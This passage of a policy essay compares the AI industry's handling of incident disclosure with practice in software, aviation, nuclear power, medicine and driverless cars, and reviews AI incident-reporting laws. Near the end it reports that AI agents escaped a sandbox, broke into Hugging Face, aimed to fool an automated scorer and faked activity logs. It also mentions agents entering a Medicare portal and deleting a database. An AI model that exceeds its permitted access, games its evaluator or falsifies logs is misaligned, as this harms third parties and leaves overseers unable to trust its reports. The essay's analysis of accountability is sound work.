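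The sellers of coding agents mostly escape these duties too. Under the GDPR, accidentally destroying personal data counts as a breach, so an incident like PocketOS's might well have required a report if it had happened in Europe. PocketOS would have had to tell the car rental businesses, which would then have decided whether to tell the regulator. Cursor and Anthropic would probably have had no duty to tell anyone, unless they were also handling the personal data.

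The SEC's rule gives companies more discretion. The four-day disclosure deadline starts only when the company itself decides that an incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay, but a very large company can honestly conclude that an incident that ruined a small customer doesn't matter to its investors. The rule normally doesn't cover privately owned developers.

The rule may also not last. In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal it, or else to narrow it and add a safe harbour that would protect companies from some penalties over forward-looking statements about cybersecurity (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). An attempt in Congress to overturn the rule had already failed, according to LexBlog.

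Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 to speed up the reporting of cyber incidents, but the rule that would put it into effect isn't final. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a detailed rule in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and then aimed for September 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The draft under review isn't public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's October briefing, lists which organisations and incidents the rule will cover among the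 open questions. So nobody outside government can yet say whether it will apply to any AI developer.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system. On 19 July 2024, it sent customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff at airlines, hospitals and banks had to repair many of the machines by hand.

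CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, apologised on the day of the crash. Eighteen days later, the company published a root-cause analysis that is much more precise than most of what AI companies have published. The update required Falcon to compare 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests hadn't caught the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st position. CrowdStrike had also sent the update to everyone at once. It promised to release future updates in stages, let customers control when they received them, and hire two outside firms to review its code and its quality checks.

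A congressional committee asked Kurtz to testify, but CrowdStrike sent Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president, who apologised again and took questions. OpenAI later similarly sent Kwon to Australia in place of Altman.

Delta Air Lines suffered more than any other American carrier. ASIS International reported that it cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, affecting roughly 1.3 million people, and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October for more than $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike had admitted that the update was defective, but not that it was responsible for all of Delta's losses. It and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and the airline's refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta's chief executive said the only help offered was free consulting advice. Fortune (2024) reported both sides. CrowdStrike's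 argument may have some merit, since other airlines received the same update and recovered sooner.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta proceed with much of its case against CrowdStrike, including claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. An admission by CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, helped Delta get that far. In August 2024, while accepting a joke award at a hackers' conference for the year's most epic failure, he said the company had got things "horribly wrong". Ellerbe cited those words in her ruling, which AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes. She also relied on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer.

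The court made fairly modest use of the admission. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, and Ellerbe called the standard "indulgent". Delta still has to prove gross negligence at trial, where what CrowdStrike did or didn't test will count for much more than a speech at an awards ceremony. But the court did quote an executive's good-humoured admission of a mistake, and other executives who make such admissions will have noticed.

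The press disagreed about who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) presented the ruling as a success for Delta, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presented it as a defeat. Both readings make sense, because most of the claims survived but the contract may cap what they are worth. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects a limit in the single-digit millions. If the cap were $5 million:

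- Maximum recovery as a share of a $500 million loss: $5 million ÷ $500 million = 1%

Delta has argued that the liability cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, so its gross negligence claim matters a great deal. An airline with its own legal department is therefore in nearly the same position as the hypothetical small business with a $200 subscription.

Eighteen months after Delta sued CrowdStrike, the two companies were still gathering evidence, according to CrowdStrike's accounts for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026. No court appears to have ruled on fault or damages since.

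Other claimants have done worse. A federal court dismissed the passengers' suit in June 2025 because federal law bars state-law claims about airline services, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on 20 May. Neither court decided whether CrowdStrike had been careless. Chiem (2026) reported in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* that the passengers asked the full court in June to reconsider. A suit by investors also failed. Meanwhile, Delta was the company that passengers dealt with directly, much like PocketOS when the rental cars had no bookings. It has had to defend a class action from its passengers over refunds, Jones reported for The Register, and the US transport department investigated its slow recovery before closing the case in 2026.

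CrowdStrike paid for the outage, though not mainly to the people it harmed. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists related expenses, after insurance, of $60.1 million in one financial year, $117.7 million in the next and $18.1 million in the following quarter, a total of about $196 million. Much of this went to lawyers and other professional help. The company also gave customers "commitment packages" that included extra products, and offered some customers settlements, which it described as immaterial in size and entirely covered by insurance.

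Some victims may have been compensated from elsewhere. An insurer told an Illinois court that third parties had already fully compensated United Airlines, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The insurer had an interest in making this claim because it was trying to avoid paying.

### Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof that they had logged in, and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft, which hadn't detected it.

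The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the intrusion. President Biden had created this panel of officials and private experts, loosely modelled on the body that investigates American air crashes (Greene, 2025, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*). The board couldn't fine anyone or force witnesses to appear. But in its April 2024 report, it found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", blamed a series of avoidable errors, and concluded that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

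The board also found that Microsoft had left a public error uncorrected for months. In September 2023, Microsoft published a theory of how the hackers got the key. By November it had told the board that the post was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. METR similarly corrected OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack, but the board could also judge Microsoft's managers and priorities, which METR could not do for OpenAI.

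On 13 June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for "each and every one of the issues" in the report. This admission is broader than any OpenAI has made, because Smith accepted faults that somebody else had identified, and a company that lists its own faults can leave out the worst ones.

Microsoft also changed how it pays its top executives. From July 2024, a third of the part of their annual bonus that depends on individual performance would depend on their work on cybersecurity. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year that had just ended, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, mostly because of shares. So the cut was worth about 7% of what he ended up with:

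- Bonus given up: $10.7 million − $5.2 million = $5.5 million
- As a share of total pay: $5.5 million ÷ $79.1 million = 7%

No AI company discussed so far has announced even this much. Tying pay to security every year is probably more useful than the single cut, since it gives executives a reason to care after the hearings are over. But Microsoft's own directors decide whether an executive has done well enough on security, and the people whose email the hackers read received nothing from the change.

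In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board's, citing "misuse of resources", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The board was still investigating a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Senators asked the department to restore the board that May, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2025), and in September Greene still described its future as undecided. It doesn't appear to have resumed work since.

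### How far AI companies follow the custom

AI companies mostly respond to failures as software companies did before them. Replit's repairs, Railway's 48-hour delay and OpenAI's technical report all follow the tradition of the published postmortem. Software companies have also long blamed the customer's set-up, as Delta found. An AI company that apologises and then disputes what it owes isn't unusual either. CrowdStrike admitted its mistake more fully and more quickly than OpenAI did, and it is still resisting Delta's claim more than two years later.

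This weakens the charge that AI companies have set a precedent, but also suggests that pending cases may not produce much. The 1% that Delta might recover is a better guide to what a business customer of an AI company can expect than the lack of judgments so far.

People heard about AI companies' failures more slowly than about CrowdStrike's, but the AI companies are only partly to blame, because nobody could have concealed 8.5 million crashed computers. Microsoft is a closer comparison for OpenAI, since it also missed an intrusion until an outsider noticed. OpenAI did worse than Microsoft, though, because it held back what it had already found.

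The other big difference is who was harmed. The software industry's customs for handling failures developed between companies and their customers, and CrowdStrike gave away products because it wanted renewals. OpenAI had no such reason to please Services Australia. An official investigator would be especially useful to victims who have no relationship with the company, but the United States had dismissed the members of its only board for major cyber incidents 18 months before the agents broke in.

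## How aviation, nuclear power, medicine and driverless cars treat admissions

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, already has the staff and legal powers to investigate. It can demand records and question witnesses, and it publishes its view of the probable cause, but it can't fine anyone or award compensation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, can suspend licences and seek penalties, and courts decide what airlines and manufacturers owe.

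Nuclear power, medicine and driverless cars also try to learn from failures without giving up on punishment or compensation, with mixed success.

### Crash reports that claimants can't use

Under the U.S. Code, nobody can use any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a suit for damages over that accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a court in Washington State threw out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

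The rule lets the board name a probable cause without, in effect, deciding who will pay. It also gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to dispute the board's wording. Claimants still have plenty of evidence, because courts generally admit the separate factual reports that the board's investigators write, and claimants can demand maintenance records and question witnesses themselves.

OpenAI had no such protection for its own account of the Hugging Face breach. With an independent investigator, the company would not have had to choose between being candid and protecting itself legally. The plaintiffs now suing OpenAI would have had fewer useful quotations, but they could still have demanded the agents' activity logs.

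### A safe harbour for pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and had told its own airline, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so within months NASA took over receiving the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. NASA then removes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone.

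The FAA may still hear about a violation from somebody else, such as an air traffic controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it

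This is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who report a failure from some penalties, under fairly strict conditions. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name. A pilot who lands on the wrong runway can therefore get protection, unless the plane crashes.

OpenAI wouldn't have met the last condition in the Medicare case, since it took weeks to report the breach. The comparison with NASA's system is loose, because that system mainly protects individuals. Airlines have a separate FAA programme for disclosing their own violations. To avoid a fine, an airline has to tell the FAA before the agency finds out, stop the violation at once and agree on a lasting fix, which the FAA then checks. The FAA programme is a better model for AI companies, because an airline gets leniency only if somebody outside it verifies the change.

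### Paying without admitting anything

Under the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty that covers most international flights, an airline must compensate for the death or injury of a passenger in an accident even if it took every reasonable precaution. This applies to proven losses of up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies) per passenger, or roughly $200,000. The airline can avoid paying for losses above that amount only by proving that it wasn't negligent or that somebody else was entirely to blame.

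The European Union also requires its airlines to make an advance payment for a family's immediate needs within 15 days of identifying who is entitled to compensation. Under the treaty, this payment isn't an admission of liability, so an airline can help a family while investigators are still looking for the wreckage. In Australia, by contrast, OpenAI has admitted to handling the breach badly but hasn't offered to reimburse anyone.

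The treaty protects passengers, who are customers. If a plane falls on someone's house, the householder has to rely on other law. British law makes the aircraft's owner pay for damage on the ground without proof of negligence, while in much of the United States the householder has to prove fault. Services Australia is in the householder's position because it was not a customer.

Automatic liability suits aviation partly because crashes are rare and easy to recognise. It would be harder to apply to agents, since people could argue for years about whether reading a badly protected file counts as damage, although deleting a database clearly does.

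### Nuclear power's deadlines of one, four and eight hours

American nuclear plants have to telephone their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), within hours of many kinds of trouble. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets three main deadlines, and the version in force in July 2026 included these triggers:

| Deadline | Examples of what the plant must report |
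|---|---|
| One hour | Declaring an emergency, or departing from the plant's operating limits because safety requires it |
| Four hours | A shutdown that the operating limits require, or a safety event about which the plant plans a press release |
| Eight hours | Serious damage to the plant's main safety barriers, or taking a radioactively contaminated person to hospital |

The clock usually starts when the event occurs, so an operator gains nothing by being slow to notice. An operator that discovers an old problem must still report it if it occurred within the previous three years. The operator doesn't need to understand the event before calling. It must immediately pass on "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", and keep a telephone line open if the NRC asks. So a nuclear operator couldn't excuse a delay by saying that it wanted more facts first, as Kwon did.

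The NRC says it wants such fast reports because it may need to act at once to protect the public, and because it needs accurate information when people are worried. The second reason also applies to the Medicare breach, in which Australian officials had to rely on OpenAI's description of what its agent had done.

These deadlines may soon loosen. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, asked the NRC to stop requiring notifications of non-emergency events, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021). The operators have a decent argument, because NRC inspectors work full time at every plant and would hear about most of these events anyway. But NRC staff warned that cutting some of the reports could "unacceptably degrade" the agency's awareness of significant events and make the industry less open.

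*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed updating the requirements in September 2026 as part of a much larger overhaul. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), listed the proposal for May and the final rule for 23 November. Since the proposal was about four months late, the final rule will probably be late too. Even if the NRC drops some of the calls, its inspectors will still work at the plants, whereas no government inspector works inside OpenAI.

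The regulator also punishes operators, especially those that mislead it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC fined the operator $5.45 million. The company later paid $28 million, about five times as much, in a deal with federal prosecutors, who had accused it of misleading the NRC about its inspections.

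### Peer review and the shared insurance pool

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant, watches staff work and grades the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, which makes it easier for staff to speak freely. But the companies' chief executives hear how their plants compare with others, and the industry's own insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

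INPO's influence has depended on having a regulator behind it. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's directors, and the top two executives left.

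Like INPO, METR sees confidential material when it reviews Anthropic and can't order changes. It depends less on the industry's managers than INPO does, and it publishes its conclusions. But no insurer charges Anthropic more after a poor review, and no regulator is ready to shut down a model that METR has criticised.

Nuclear operators also have to prove in advance that they can pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of a large reactor to carry $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each reactor it owns:

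- Contributions from about 95 reactors: 95 × $166 million = $15.8 billion
- Total with the private insurance: $15.8 billion + $0.5 billion = $16.3 billion

Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the operator has to give up most of its legal defences in a severe nuclear accident, so victims don't need an admission or proof of negligence. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island. The Act also benefits the industry by capping operators' liability, which critics fairly call a subsidy. Congress would have to decide who pays for damage above the cap.

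The shared pool also gives every operator a reason to care about INPO's grades, because each could lose a lot of money through another's carelessness. A similar pool for AI developers would give Anthropic a financial interest in whether OpenAI's test environments are secure.

### The Michigan hospitals that admitted errors and paid

Hospital doctors have long met privately to discuss what went wrong with a patient. American law keeps many of these discussions out of court, much as it does NTSB reports. Patients can still sue, using their medical records as evidence, and licensing boards can discipline doctors. But for a long time hospitals' lawyers advised doctors to say little to the patient.

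In July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System changed how it handled claims. It investigated each one, and if it found a medical error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. If it found no error, it explained why and defended itself vigorously. By February 2003, it was also looking for injuries itself, through reports from staff and families, and using what it learned to make care safer.

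*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) used 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007 to compare the years before and after the program began.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
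| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Share of closed claims that received money | 50.5% | 42.8% |

Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospitals' revenue. Nearly all of the improvement came from lawsuits, since the fall in other claims was small enough to be chance. Staff reports of incidents to the hospitals' risk managers rose from 2,660 in the last year before the programme to 15,650 seven years later. This is encouraging, because staff might have kept quiet once they knew the hospitals would tell patients.

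The study can't show that honesty caused the savings, because it had no comparison group and claims were falling across Michigan, which in 1994 had made malpractice suits harder to bring. Kachalia and colleagues do point out that the hospitals' total costs were about 39% below their own actuaries' prediction. But Richard Boothman, who co-wrote the study, had led the programme, so the result needed outside confirmation.

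Medical Economics describes a later study of patients with digestive illnesses, which found that the average cost of a claim fell from $167,309 to $81,107. The study adds little because it covered the same health system and only 66 claims. Kachalia and other colleagues produced better evidence in 2018, when they studied Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted a similar approach and this time included comparison hospitals. Some of the hospitals saw fewer new claims and lower legal bills, none did worse, and the amounts paid to patients didn't change significantly. The safest conclusion is that hospitals can admit errors and offer money without going broke, though it is less certain that they save as much as Michigan did.

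It's also unclear how well the patients did, because the study didn't survey them. Paid claims at Michigan fell from about 53 a year to 32. Care may have become safer, or patients may have been satisfied with an honest explanation, but it's also possible that some injured people accepted an apology when they should have had money.

Michigan usually settled in the hospital's name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments. Like a blameless postmortem, this protected the person who made the mistake, but the hospital still paid.

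### Why an apology alone may backfire

By 2019, 39 American states and the District of Columbia had laws that keep doctors' apologies out of malpractice trials, according to *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (Viscusi, McMichael and Van Horn, 2019). Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and that patients would then sue less.

The three researchers checked whether this happened. Their data, described in an earlier draft by McMichael and colleagues, included every malpractice claim against 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. States passed their apology laws at different times, so the researchers could compare doctors who had the protection with similar doctors who didn't.

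McMichael and colleagues found that apology laws made doctors who don't regularly perform surgery more likely to be sued and raised the average payment. They found no significant benefit for surgeons. *The Failure of 'Sorry'* (McMichael, 2017), a separate study of more than 16 million hospital stays, found no sign that the laws made doctors less likely to order unnecessary treatment for fear of being sued.

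The difference between surgeons and other doctors suggests an explanation. A patient who wakes up from surgery with a new injury already suspects a mistake, but one whose doctor missed an early sign of illness may never find out unless the doctor apologises. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient now knows to hire a lawyer and look for other evidence. Larry Van Horn told Claims Journal (2019) that "'Sorry' is not enough" because people sue for money.

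Adding an offer could reverse this effect. In an invented example, a patient has suffered $100,000 of harm and has a 50% chance of winning in court. The patient's lawyer would take a third of any award, and the hospital would spend $40,000 on its defence.

- What the patient can expect from suing: 50% × $100,000 × 2/3 = about $33,000
- What the hospital can expect to pay: 50% × $100,000 + $40,000 = $90,000

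Any offer between those figures leaves both sides better off, so a hospital that apologises and offers $60,000 will probably avoid a lawsuit. If it apologises without offering money, the patient learns that there was an error and may find better evidence. If that raises the patient's chance of winning to 70%, suing is worth about $47,000 to the patient, so the apology has made a lawsuit more attractive.

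The findings of the Michigan and apology-law studies are compatible, because the Michigan study looked at a hospital that investigated, apologised and paid, while the apology-law study looked at laws that only made it safer to apologise. Offering compensation also makes an apology more believable, because it costs the hospital money.

AI companies that have apologised have mostly offered no compensation. The medical evidence suggests that this invites lawsuits, but an AI company has much less to fear from its victims than a hospital does. Where a contract caps what a customer can claim, the company saves little by settling early. Michigan's compensation offers made financial sense because its patients could credibly threaten to sue for hundreds of thousands of dollars. AI companies probably won't make similar offers until their own victims can credibly threaten to sue for that much.

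### How Cruise lost its permits

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) controlled. The driver fled. The taxi struck the woman and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath the car. She survived with serious injuries.

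Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next day, when they met state and federal regulators. They played a video of the crash and planned to rely on it instead of describing the dragging themselves. But a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also showed journalists a version that ended before the car moved again, and it left the dragging out of its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

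California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video on 3 October, but the DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. Its main grounds were that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped running its driverless cars across the country.

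Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It didn't find that staff had set out to deceive officials in the meetings. Although the firm was working for Cruise, its report was critical enough of the company to be believable.

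The official penalties came in 2024:

- California Public Utilities Commission, for withholding information: $112,500
- NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports: $1,500,000
- Federal prosecutors, for a false report: $500,000
- Total: $2,112,500

Cruise admitted in its agreement with prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. According to press reports, it settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, several times what all the government agencies together received.

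GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines, because it couldn't earn money or improve its service without driving. The fines played no part in GM's decision, and the misleading account probably wasn't the only cause. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, and the DMV might have suspended Cruise for the dragging alone. Cruise also had to recall all 950 of its cars to fix the software.

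The Cruise case is still the clearest example of an AI company facing serious consequences for an incomplete admission. California could impose them quickly because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate. OpenAI didn't need a permit to train the agents that entered the Medicare portal, so officials had no permit to revoke.

In Cruise's case, blame also went to the company, whose taxi had no one in the driver's seat who could take the blame instead. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided against charging Uber, and the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

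NHTSA first issued its reporting rule, a standing order, in 2021. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report serious crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. For fully automated cars, they must also file monthly reports of minor crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage. Under the previous version, they had one day to report a serious crash and had to provide an update after ten days. A company that doesn't comply can be fined roughly $28,000 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

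The longer deadline may help if it produces more complete reports. Cruise met the old one-day deadline with a report that left out the most important fact. A deadline is useful only if somebody checks the report against other evidence, as the DMV eventually did in this case.

### When it pays to report

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the Harvard legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out when somebody who has broken a rule will confess. In the simplest version, a company pays one penalty if it reports an incident and a larger one if it conceals the incident and gets caught. It reports when:

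penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for concealment

If the penalty is $1 million after reporting and $10 million for discovered concealment, reporting costs a company less than concealment when it expects the chance of discovery to be above 10% ($1 million ÷ $10 million). At a 30% chance, the expected cost of concealment is $3 million, so the company reports, but at 5% it is only $500,000, so the company keeps quiet.

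So a safe harbour can still carry a substantial penalty. A government could set the penalty for reporting just below what a silent company would expect to pay. With a 10% chance of discovery, that is slightly under $1 million. The company then has almost the same reason to prevent the incident as before, and officials save the cost of looking for it. If the government waived the penalty entirely, more companies would report, but they would have less reason to be careful. The FAA limits this problem by refusing protection for deliberate violations and accidents.

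The arithmetic changes when both penalties are close to zero. If reporting costs $1,000 and concealment costs $10,000, the threshold is still 10%, but no large company would notice either amount. Bad publicity and lost customers then decide the matter. Suppose that announcing an incident costs a company $2 million in bad publicity, and that being caught hiding one costs $5 million:

- With no legal penalties: $2 million ÷ $5 million = 40%
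- With a $45 million penalty for concealment: $2 million ÷ $50 million = 4%

The penalty will lead a company that sees a 5% chance of discovery to report when it would otherwise stay silent. A safe harbour can't achieve this alone, because a promise to waive a penalty gives the company no incentive to report if the penalty is negligible.

An AI company is in roughly this situation when its agent has entered someone else's computer, because the victim often can't tell that anything happened. OpenAI eventually reported the Medicare breach, but a less scrupulous company doing the same calculation would have kept quiet.

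Companies don't always weigh the risks before deciding what to disclose. Cameras, rescue workers and a surviving victim gave Cruise almost no chance of hiding what its car had done, so the model predicts that it would have told regulators everything. But its employees were busy correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision, and no one made sure that officials heard the full account. A rule requiring one named person to certify that account might have helped, though larger penalties might not have made much difference.

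Kaplow and Shavell's basic model also assumes the company knows what it did. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, published the same year, the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out that a company that monitors itself closely will find more violations and may end up paying more. It may then monitor less. If OpenAI were fined for every incident it found in its old records, while rivals that never looked paid nothing, it would be foolish to keep looking. Aviation and nuclear power partly avoid this by counting the reporting deadline from when the event happens, or from when the person should have known about it, so failing to look is no defence.

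## What AI incident-reporting laws require

Until recently, AI developers faced no deadlines like the nuclear industry's for reporting incidents by telephone. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since enacted their own laws. Lawmakers drafted all of these laws before the incidents of 2026, mostly with much larger disasters in mind.

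California's law is SB 53, and New York's is the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the resulting amendments in March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act contains two incident-reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds specific deadlines to Article 55.

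| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services (for urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police) | $1 million per violation | Yes, since January 2026 |
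| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No, starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest cases | The national market regulator | Set by each country | Not in practice |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |

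New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but the two periods start at different moments. New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that a reportable incident has occurred, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). A company that took two weeks to decide would therefore have 17 days in total.

The penalties also differ in size. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the EU's 3% comes to €900 million, while California's $1 million would hardly matter. California's penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers must report incidents but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

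Article 73 has little practical effect yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### California's definition of an incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury
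- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth category also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

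If a foreign spy copied OpenAI's best model, SB 53 wouldn't require the company to report the theft unless somebody got hurt. The law's whistleblower provisions are slightly broader, since they also cover stolen weights that lead to property damage. The narrow reporting requirement was deliberate. A bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists, among the changes to the bill, limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

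Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. They consider it an exceptionally high threshold for such a light reporting duty. California requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A government would also learn of 50 deaths without a company's report. They are right, because reports are most useful when they tell a government something it doesn't already know.

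The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and doubted that the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The evidence of deception has since grown stronger. METR found that the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, and Mission Local reported that they had also faked parts of their activity logs.

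KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also says SB 53 didn't apply because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which covers tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Whether the incident showed a catastrophic risk is harder to judge. The damage was small, but the legal test is what the behaviour demonstrates, and it is fairly alarming that hundreds of agents cooperated on a break-in nobody ordered.

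California's officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports, so he had much less evidence.

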